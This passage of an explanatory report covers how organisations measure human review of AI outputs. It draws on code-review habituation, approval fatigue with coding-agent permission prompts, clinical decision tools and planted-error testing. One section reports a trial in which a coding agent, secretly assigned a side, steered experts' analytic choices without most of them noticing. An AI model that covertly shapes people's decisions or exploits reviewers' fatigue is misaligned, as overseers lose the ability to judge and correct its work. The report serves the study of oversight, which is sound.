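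The sample must include accepted cases, because only they can contain missed errors. Suppose the benefits office checks all 105 overrides and a random fifth of its 895 acceptances, or 179 files. On average, those 179 files will contain eight of the 40 accepted errors, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40. If the office finds eight errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 77 accepted errors, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 44% to 78%. To narrow that range, the office would have to check more acceptances.

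Second reviewers also make mistakes, and when the model is good, their mistakes can outnumber the model's. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the second reviewer 3% of the time, a sample of 1,000 files contains ten wrong recommendations, but the second reviewer will also disagree with about 30 correct ones. Counting every disagreement as a model error would put the model's error rate at about 4%. A third person can settle the 40 or so disagreements without rereading the other 960 files. This would miss the few cases where the model and the second reviewer made the same mistake, so the third person should also review a small sample of agreements, without knowing which files were disputed.

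Reviewers' standards can also shift over the months, which would make an unchanged model appear to improve or decline. The office can detect this by putting some old files back into the sample and comparing the reviewers' new answers with the old ones.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Often, people can check whether a decision was right only if a particular option was chosen. The bail researchers could not observe whether detained defendants would have reoffended or missed court if released, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017.

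A system can look much better than it is when only the cases it flags are tested. Suppose a model recommends a biopsy for 200 of 1,000 thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck), and doctors accept every recommendation. The biopsies find 60 cancers, but another 16 are among the 800 nodules that nobody tested. The model found every cancer in the hospital's records, but only 60 of the 76 that exist, or 79%. The hospital can see every unnecessary biopsy, while the missed cancers may go undetected for years.

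Li and Wang (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that research datasets limited to patients with a complete set of tests may leave out low-risk nodules, which are the most relevant to deciding when a biopsy is unnecessary. They also note that a biopsy or an operation may reveal a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Even complete laboratory results therefore wouldn't show which diagnoses had helped.

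A simple statistical correction may not solve the problem, because reviewers' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A judge may release one high-risk defendant and detain another with the same score because the first has a stable home, which the score ignores. If the first stays out of trouble, the court learns little about how the second would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem because the court they studied assigned cases almost at random.

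When the potential harm is small, an organisation can obtain the missing outcomes itself. A lender could approve a small random share of the loans it would normally refuse and see how many people repay. A hospital couldn't justify random biopsies of harmless-looking nodules, but it could follow those patients for longer with ultrasound.

In a benefits office, appeals mainly reveal wrong refusals, since people seldom appeal against an award. They also miss wrong refusals when the claimant is unable or unwilling to appeal. Blinded second review works better here because an officer can decide a refused claim from the file whether or not the claimant appealed.

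### When confirmations become the answer key

Some organisations avoid the work of independent review by treating reviewers' final decisions as correct. The model's measured error rate is then the same as the override rate, and reviewers appear to catch every error.

In the benefits office, this method gives the model an accuracy of 89.5%, close to the true 90%, but only because the 45 false overrides nearly cancel out the 40 missed errors. If officers become less careful and overrides fall from 105 to 78, the model's measured accuracy rises to 92.2% even though the model hasn't changed. If officers accept everything, measured accuracy reaches 100%. A manager who responds to the better figures by giving officers more claims to review would make the problem worse.

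Confirmations cause further damage when the organisation uses them to retrain the model. Suppose 50 claims involve back pay and the model wrongly recommends refusing all of them. Officers catch 20 of the errors and confirm the other 30, so the new training data contain 20 correct grants and 30 wrong refusals for the same kind of claim. A model that learns the most common answer will keep recommending refusal, and it will score 60% when tested against the same decisions, even though it is wrong on every one of these claims.

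In this simple example, retraining corrects the mistake only if officers catch more than half of the errors of that kind. An overall catch rate of 60% does not guarantee this, since officers may catch nearly all arithmetic slips but hardly any errors about back pay. The errors that remain after retraining are those that reviewers accept most often.

Experiments with data annotators support the concern. In 2016, Berzak and colleagues found that when annotators corrected a program's analysis of sentence grammar, their answers moved towards the program's output. Their labels were worse than those people produced from scratch, and made the program appear more accurate than it was.

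Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found a similar effect with language models in 2025. In their experiment, 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, where more than one label could be reasonable. Suggestions from a language model didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident. The annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models scored higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels made without help.

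An organisation can limit the damage by recording, for each label, whether the reviewer accepted the model's output, overrode it or decided without the model. It should keep the independently decided cases out of the training data and use them to test each new version. If it needs confirmations for training, it can give more weight to cases where, according to the log, the reviewer examined the evidence, although that too only suggests that the label is right.

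### Decisions with no single right answer

In some decisions, two competent people can reasonably choose different options, and no second review or later outcome will show that either was wrong. The catch rate has no meaning here, but an organisation can still measure how much the model influences people by randomising what it recommends:

influence = share choosing option A when the model recommends A − share choosing A when it recommends B

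One measure of a model's influence is how much more often people choose an option when the model recommends it than when it recommends against it in similar cases. The difference is zero if people ignore the model and 100 percentage points if they always follow it. An ordinary log can't provide this figure, because people who agree with a recommendation might have made the same choice without it.

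*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, used this method. Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect from data worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

The analysis involved four choices on the way to the recommendation. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out, participants could:

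- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at changes over time
- study all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- weight farms by production or count each one equally

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

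Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, the agent's influence was 72 percentage points. When the agent argued against a side that a participant had already taken, the participant switched in 60% of cases.

The agent's lean had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory comparison suggests that the agent could affect the outcome through the earlier choices even when its final advice had less effect. An organisation that asks a person to confirm only the final recommendation would miss most of that influence.

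Asking the participants wouldn't have revealed much either. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately, so forgetting what they chose doesn't explain why so few mentioned the agent.

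The trial doesn't show that the agent made the analyses worse. Both options were defensible in each case, and someone with no strong preference may reasonably accept a well-argued suggestion. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. The same agent can therefore reduce errors and still make decisions that the organisation thinks its experts are making.

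The trial has several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also told the agent to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary assistant.

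An ordinary assistant isn't neutral. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many teams use the same model, they may all reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Some experiments use a gentler version of the method and withhold advice at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received AI advice on every case except one, chosen at random. That case showed what they decided without advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used both approaches. One group received no advice on two randomly chosen tasks, and the other received a recommendation for the alternative option on two of theirs.

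A benefits office could use the method when officers decide whether to interview a claimant or settle the claim on paper. Suppose the model recommends an interview for a random 100 of 200 suitable claims and a paper decision for the other 100. Officers interview 70 claimants in the first group and 40 in the second, so the model's influence is 30 percentage points. The logged override rate would be 35%, which might look like healthy independence. The office should tell officers in advance that it sometimes varies recommendations, and vary them only where either option would be fair to the claimant. It shouldn't randomise a recommendation to refuse someone's allowance.

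## How overrides, errors and review time change as reviews accumulate

Few studies have followed the same reviewers over months of use, which is necessary to see how they change. In some, reviewers approved more and commented less over time, while in others their own work improved. Hardly any measured the catch rate more than once.

### Seven months of code review

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI coding agents submit proposed changes called pull requests. A human reviewer can approve a change, ask for corrections or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests. They compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

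| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rate of requests for changes, the closest equivalent to overrides, fell by half. The difference between the first and second halves of reviews was smaller, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth of them is one or two. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

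The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise in approval. Later pull requests were about as large as earlier ones, so reviewers were not getting smaller changes to check. In models that included both experience and the calendar date, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. Approval of human programmers' requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

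The rise in approval may still reflect better code. The study did not measure whether the agents' changes were correct, and the companies behind all four of the main agents updated them during 2025. Approval rose for the agents' code but not for human programmers' code, as would be expected if only the agents improved. Better code could also explain the link between approval and experience. A developer who has used an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them, so the code they review would improve as they gained experience.

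Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. Suppose approvals never came with comments on specific lines, and all other reviews consistently averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals alone would then cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole decline. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the decline than this, but the fall in comments is still weak evidence that people were reading less carefully.

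The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of the delay is probably time in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read for longer. The researchers suggest that people may have built up a backlog or put off routine requests from agents.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

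Coding agents that ask permission before each command can require a developer to make dozens of decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later tested how often people notice a dangerous command and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

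A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and an automated check blocked 937 (89%).

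Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and the gap does not necessarily mean that attention declined rapidly. Testers who approve everything without reading may get through more prompts, and would then make up more of the late group.

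Suppose careful testers always block 20% of dangerous commands and hurried ones always block 4%. If 80% of the people tested early were careful, but only 10% of those tested late, the catch rate would fall from about 17% to about 6% even though no one's behavior changed. Only a very lopsided mix would produce the whole drop, so fatigue is still a plausible cause of at least part of it. To measure the decline properly, the company would need to randomize the position of the dangerous command or test the same people more than once.

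Even the early catch rate was low, so repetition can't explain most of the misses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer on a live system. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The published results omit how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands, so readers can't tell which made fewer mistakes overall.

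In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic treats this as a sign that many people click through the individual prompts. The contrast shows that the same users don't accept everything, but the two kinds of request differ in more than frequency. A plan covers a whole task, people often disagree about the best approach, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. Most single commands are routine, and if 1% of them were harmful, a 3% rejection rate would be high enough to catch every one.

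Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them while announcing that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking users to approve each action. In the same announcement, it reported that business users who adopted the new mode produced about 25% more pull requests. The company still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems.

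### Users who ask for fewer prompts

Reviewers can also switch off parts of a confirmation step. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

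These choices affect any override rate the company calculates. If people exempt the commands they trust, the remaining prompts should involve more doubtful commands, and the rejection rate should rise. But the reported rejection rate seems to have fallen. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%, compared with 97% in August 2026. Better models, new users and less careful checking could each explain the change.

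*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users of an AI agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the interruption rate at 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users.

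The two trends suggest that some people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption can come after a harmful command has already run. These figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Someone may stop the agent to correct a mistake, add a requirement or change the task.

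The comparison by experience is also limited because the figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the experienced users were unusually heavy users, who may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start. Anthropic calls the shift a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that part of it may reflect users changing the default settings, which require approval of each action, as they learn what the agent can do.

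### Medication alerts and security warnings

Topaz and colleagues (2016) found that clinicians at two Boston hospitals overrode 83% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 88% in 2013. The staff, patients and allergy records all changed over that decade, and the alerts may have become less useful, so the rise doesn't show that individual prescribers became less attentive.

A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. It covered drug alerts and reminders about recommended care received by 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not start high and then fall, which is the pattern expected if clinicians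 were getting used to them. In this study, the number of reminders clinicians had to deal with mattered more than how long they had been seeing them.

Experiments on computer security warnings give clearer evidence of habituation. Vance and colleagues (2018) repeatedly showed people the same warnings over five days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. The responses weakened with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded fewer warnings about risky permissions over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. A new colour or layout gives no information about whether an app is safe, so it should not have affected people who were only updating their view of the warnings' accuracy.

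People habituate to security warnings, which take a second or two to read and look much the same each time. A claims officer has more to notice because he reads a different file for every recommendation. He is most likely to habituate to the parts of his work that repeat, such as the confirmation button and any standard caution beside it.

### Clinicians whose first drafts improved

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, improved during the months they worked with a language model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. The model comments after the clinician decides, so the tool is a second reader rather than a confirmation step. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice, and a red mark warns of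 a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave 57 clinicians access to the tool, while 49 worked without it. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. The model also checked the second group's notes in the background without showing its warnings, so the researchers could see what would have triggered one. They tracked two measures:

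| Share of visits | With the tool, start → end | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First check of any part of the visit was red | 45% → 35% | Steady at 45–50% |
| Last check of any part was still red | 35–40% → 20% | About 40% |

The second row shows that clinicians acted on more of the warnings they received. On its own, this could mean that they had learned when the model was right or that they had started to accept its warnings too readily. The first row is more informative because the first check comes before any warning about that part of the visit, and it shows that clinicians with the tool were making fewer of the mistakes the model looks for. The hidden checks in the other group make it unlikely that easier patients or changes to the model's instructions caused the improvement.

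Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to also rated a random sample of the notes. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% in the following seven weeks.

At first, clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits in red as those without it, even though Penda's staff considered most of the warnings sound. After the first month, as clinicians gained experience with the tool, managers also began coaching them, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left a visit in red compared with their peers. The study can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of this campaign. The tenth of clinicians who were best at resolving warnings eventually left no visits in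 red, but those who were worst began leaving more in red again towards the end.

Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoid the model's warnings. Their notes grew from about 500 to 600 characters, although notes in the other group also grew, from about 400 to 490. A clinician who had always measured a patient's temperature but not recorded it could avoid a red warning by adding it to the notes. The doctors who rated the visits read the same notes, so better record-keeping could also have improved the ratings. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyse the results and write the paper.

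These clinicians learned from the model, but the study didn't test whether they became better at recognising its wrong warnings, or how they performed without the tool. A clinician who adopts the model's standards may also overlook the same problems the model does.

### A later trial at the same clinics

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45%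 lower to 8% higher). The study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Independent doctors again rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better in the group with the tool.

The trial also examined what clinicians did with 1,000 red warnings. An expert panel judged 92% of the warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The main problem here was therefore that clinicians used sound advice too little, not that they relied on the tool too much. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, which may help explain this underuse and suggests that coaching mattered in the first study.

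The trial compared the two groups over the whole period, so it can't confirm that first drafts improve with experience. Some clinicians who worked without the tool may have used it during the first study. If they had learned something lasting from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

### Learning from outcomes that contradict the model

A reviewer could also learn about a model's errors by seeing how cases turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians in two online experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

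Patients recovered at the same rates whichever label they had. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well for both groups (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
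| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still believed the drug worked better for the patients the AI had singled out. Vinas and colleagues found no sign that physicians' opinions of AI in general, or of this system, affected how often they gave the drug.

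The physicians' treatment choices removed some of the evidence they needed, which is the selective-labels problem again. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left about three from whom to learn what happens without the drug.

Missing evidence can't explain everything, though. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group. With or without an AI system, people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. Only the difference in ratings between the two patient groups therefore shows the influence of the labels.

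The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no history or test results, and trusting a classification can be reasonable in that position. The study reports totals and final ratings rather than changes from one patient to the next, so it cannot rule out that physicians were learning, but too slowly to correct their beliefs within 60 cases.

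The feedback was also much harder to use than Penda's, where clinicians received red warnings that identified what was wrong with a particular decision and suggested an action. Whether one patient recovers is only weak evidence about a label, so the physician has to keep count across dozens of cases to notice a pattern. Most offices that rely on later outcomes to teach their reviewers are closer to the physician's situation, and their outcomes arrive months late.

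A model's early record seems to matter less when reviewers can see its mistakes for themselves. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues) reports two experiments in which 713 people confirmed or corrected a box that a fictitious model had drawn around a face in a blurred photograph. For some people the model was mostly right at first and then got worse, while for others it improved. The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the model within a session, but no such effect between two sessions. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people couldn't correct the model's output, found that those who saw correct outputs first went on to rely on the model too much.

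### Detection after exposure to AI

A reviewer who loses the ability to do the task unaided will find it harder to notice what a model has missed. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) on the doctor's screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

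In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI software, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers analysed only examinations done without the software. In these, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

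The doctors may have come to depend on the software to direct their attention, but the study had no comparison group that never used it. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. In expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection. Sánchez adds seasonal variation as another possible cause. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

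A Norwegian trial found that using AI software during colonoscopy had no lasting effect on how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in total, first without the software, then with it, then without it again.

| | Before | With the software | After |
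|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Most of the apparent lasting gain, to a rate of 36.3%, disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who had found the most polyps at the start did a larger share of the later examinations. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

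Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of their timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, perhaps as recently as the day before, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of attention might therefore be temporary. If so, doctors would recover after their hospital gave up the software, but those who still use it regularly might be less attentive during an occasional breakdown.

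Two further studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found no fall in detection without it, although doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software had better results in later examinations.

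Outside medicine, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI system made people less likely to believe false news, but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot it unaided. An organisation has to test its reviewers without the model to find out whether they have kept their skills, because their results with the model don't measure what they can do unaided.

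### How long reviews take

Researchers have rarely timed the same reviewers over months of work with a model. The existing figures measure different things, and most compare people with and without AI rather than early reviews with late ones.

| Study | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Opening of a pull request to the review | Median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinician's time on a visit | Median 16.4 minutes with the tool, 13.0 without |
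| Agweyu and colleagues | Length of a consultation | Median 11 minutes in both groups |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Inspection of the bowel | Longer while the software was in use |

Only the first row has data on the same people over months as their reviews accumulate, and it includes time when nobody was looking at the code. The Norwegian inspection times come closest to measuring time spent actively checking. They cover the same doctors with and without the software, but exclude examinations in which the doctor removed or sampled tissue.

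The extra three minutes at Penda seem to have come from responding to warnings. Visits with few checks by the model took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose. The later trial found almost no difference in visit length between groups. Clinicians may have become faster at handling the warnings, or may have spent less effort on them without the coaching. The two studies may also have measured visit length differently, so the change from 16.4 to 11 minutes isn't evidence that reviews got quicker.

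Little is also known about how long people spend checking a model's drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, found few measurements of editing time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the clinician has to remember what is missing from the screen. A clinician who edits only what the draft contains could therefore get faster without finding more omissions.

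## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation that wants to follow its catch rate over time usually has too few real errors to do so. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its officers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40% between two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 97 wrong recommendations in each period. This number comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, in which *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two catch rates and *m* is their average:

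wrong recommendations per period = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂))]² ÷ (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

If the model is wrong on 2% of claims, finding 97 errors means adjudicating about 4,850 claims for the answer key in each period. At 30 minutes a claim, that takes more than 2,400 hours, and detecting smaller changes would take far more.

| Fall in the catch rate | Wrong recommendations needed per period | Claims to adjudicate at a 2% error rate |
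|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 2,100 |
| 60% to 40% | 97 | 4,850 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 19,400 |

A planted error is a recommendation that the office knows is wrong and places among real cases. Because the office already knows the correct answer to each one, 97 planted errors can replace the 4,850 adjudicated claims.

### How to plant an error

1. Collect the model's real failures. The best source is blinded second review, since the errors that officers have already overridden may be the easy ones.
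2. Give each planted error the reasoning that the model would plausibly produce. The safest way is to reuse the model's own output from the original failure and change the names, dates and amounts. A person who writes the argument from scratch may make it clumsier or more persuasive than the real thing.
3. Match the planted cases to ordinary ones in type, length and number of documents, and keep the evidence that exposes the error. A colleague can then try to pick the planted cases out of a mixed batch. If they do better than chance, the cases need more work.
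4. Set how often planted errors appear, and place them at random so that officers can't learn a schedule.
5. Block them from taking effect. The software should carry a hidden tag that stops any letter or payment, and the office should test the block before using it. The same tag keeps planted cases out of the training data and the office's statistics.
6. Score the planted errors together with matched correct cases, such as a claim with back pay that the model handled properly. An officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and only the correct cases would reveal the problem.
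7. Tell the officers afterwards which cases were planted, and show anyone who missed an error the line in the file that exposed it.

The result depends largely on which errors are chosen in the first step. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. An office that planted bigger errors in the second period than in the first would therefore see detection rise even if its officers had not improved. It can avoid this by preparing one pool of errors and dividing it at random between the periods.

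The pool of planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and found omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport baggage screening is the longest-running example of testing with planted errors. In threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the US aviation regulator was introducing the system, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that officials would collect each screener's responses on a Zip disk every three months.

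TIP typically adds a threat to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A screener who misses a planted item also gets a message, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. In the US, local security directors had to check the results every month and send anyone below a target score for more training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the federal government's auditor, GAO.

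Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether these scores predict how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They compared four years of TIP records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a 90% TIP hit rate doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

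The average hit rate rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at their job, or they may have come to recognise the test images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The records don't show which. They also lack a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids, so some of the rise could come from screeners becoming more likely to suspect any bag.

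Scoring an individual reviewer reliably takes many planted errors. Psychologists express the reliability of a test as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. Buser and colleagues calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 214 planted images per screener on average. By the last six months, when most screeners scored highly and differed little, it would have taken 324, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many. A claims officer who received one planted error a week would need about four years to reach 214. An officer who caught six of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Most offices can therefore use planted errors to judge the confirmation step as a whole but not to rank their staff.

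### Whether the test itself improves detection

Planted errors might also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter hidden among similar letters. In one experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target and revealed its position after the student answered.

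The extra displays helped people find targets in the ordinary displays, but only the kinds of target that the researchers had planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more real Ts but no more real Os. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the planted target they had seen most often.

If the same happens in the benefits office, officers who repeatedly see planted back-pay errors will get better at catching those errors but may be no better at spotting a missing letter. Their test scores would then rise faster than their catch rate on real claims. The office can check for this by holding back some kinds of error and planting them later.

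In the last experiment, half of the 81 participants received no feedback about which displays were planted. They still found more of the frequently planted targets, and feedback didn't significantly change the overall gain. In separate tests, though, only people who received feedback improved on the rarely planted target. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback partly because someone who misses a planted target would otherwise never know it was there.

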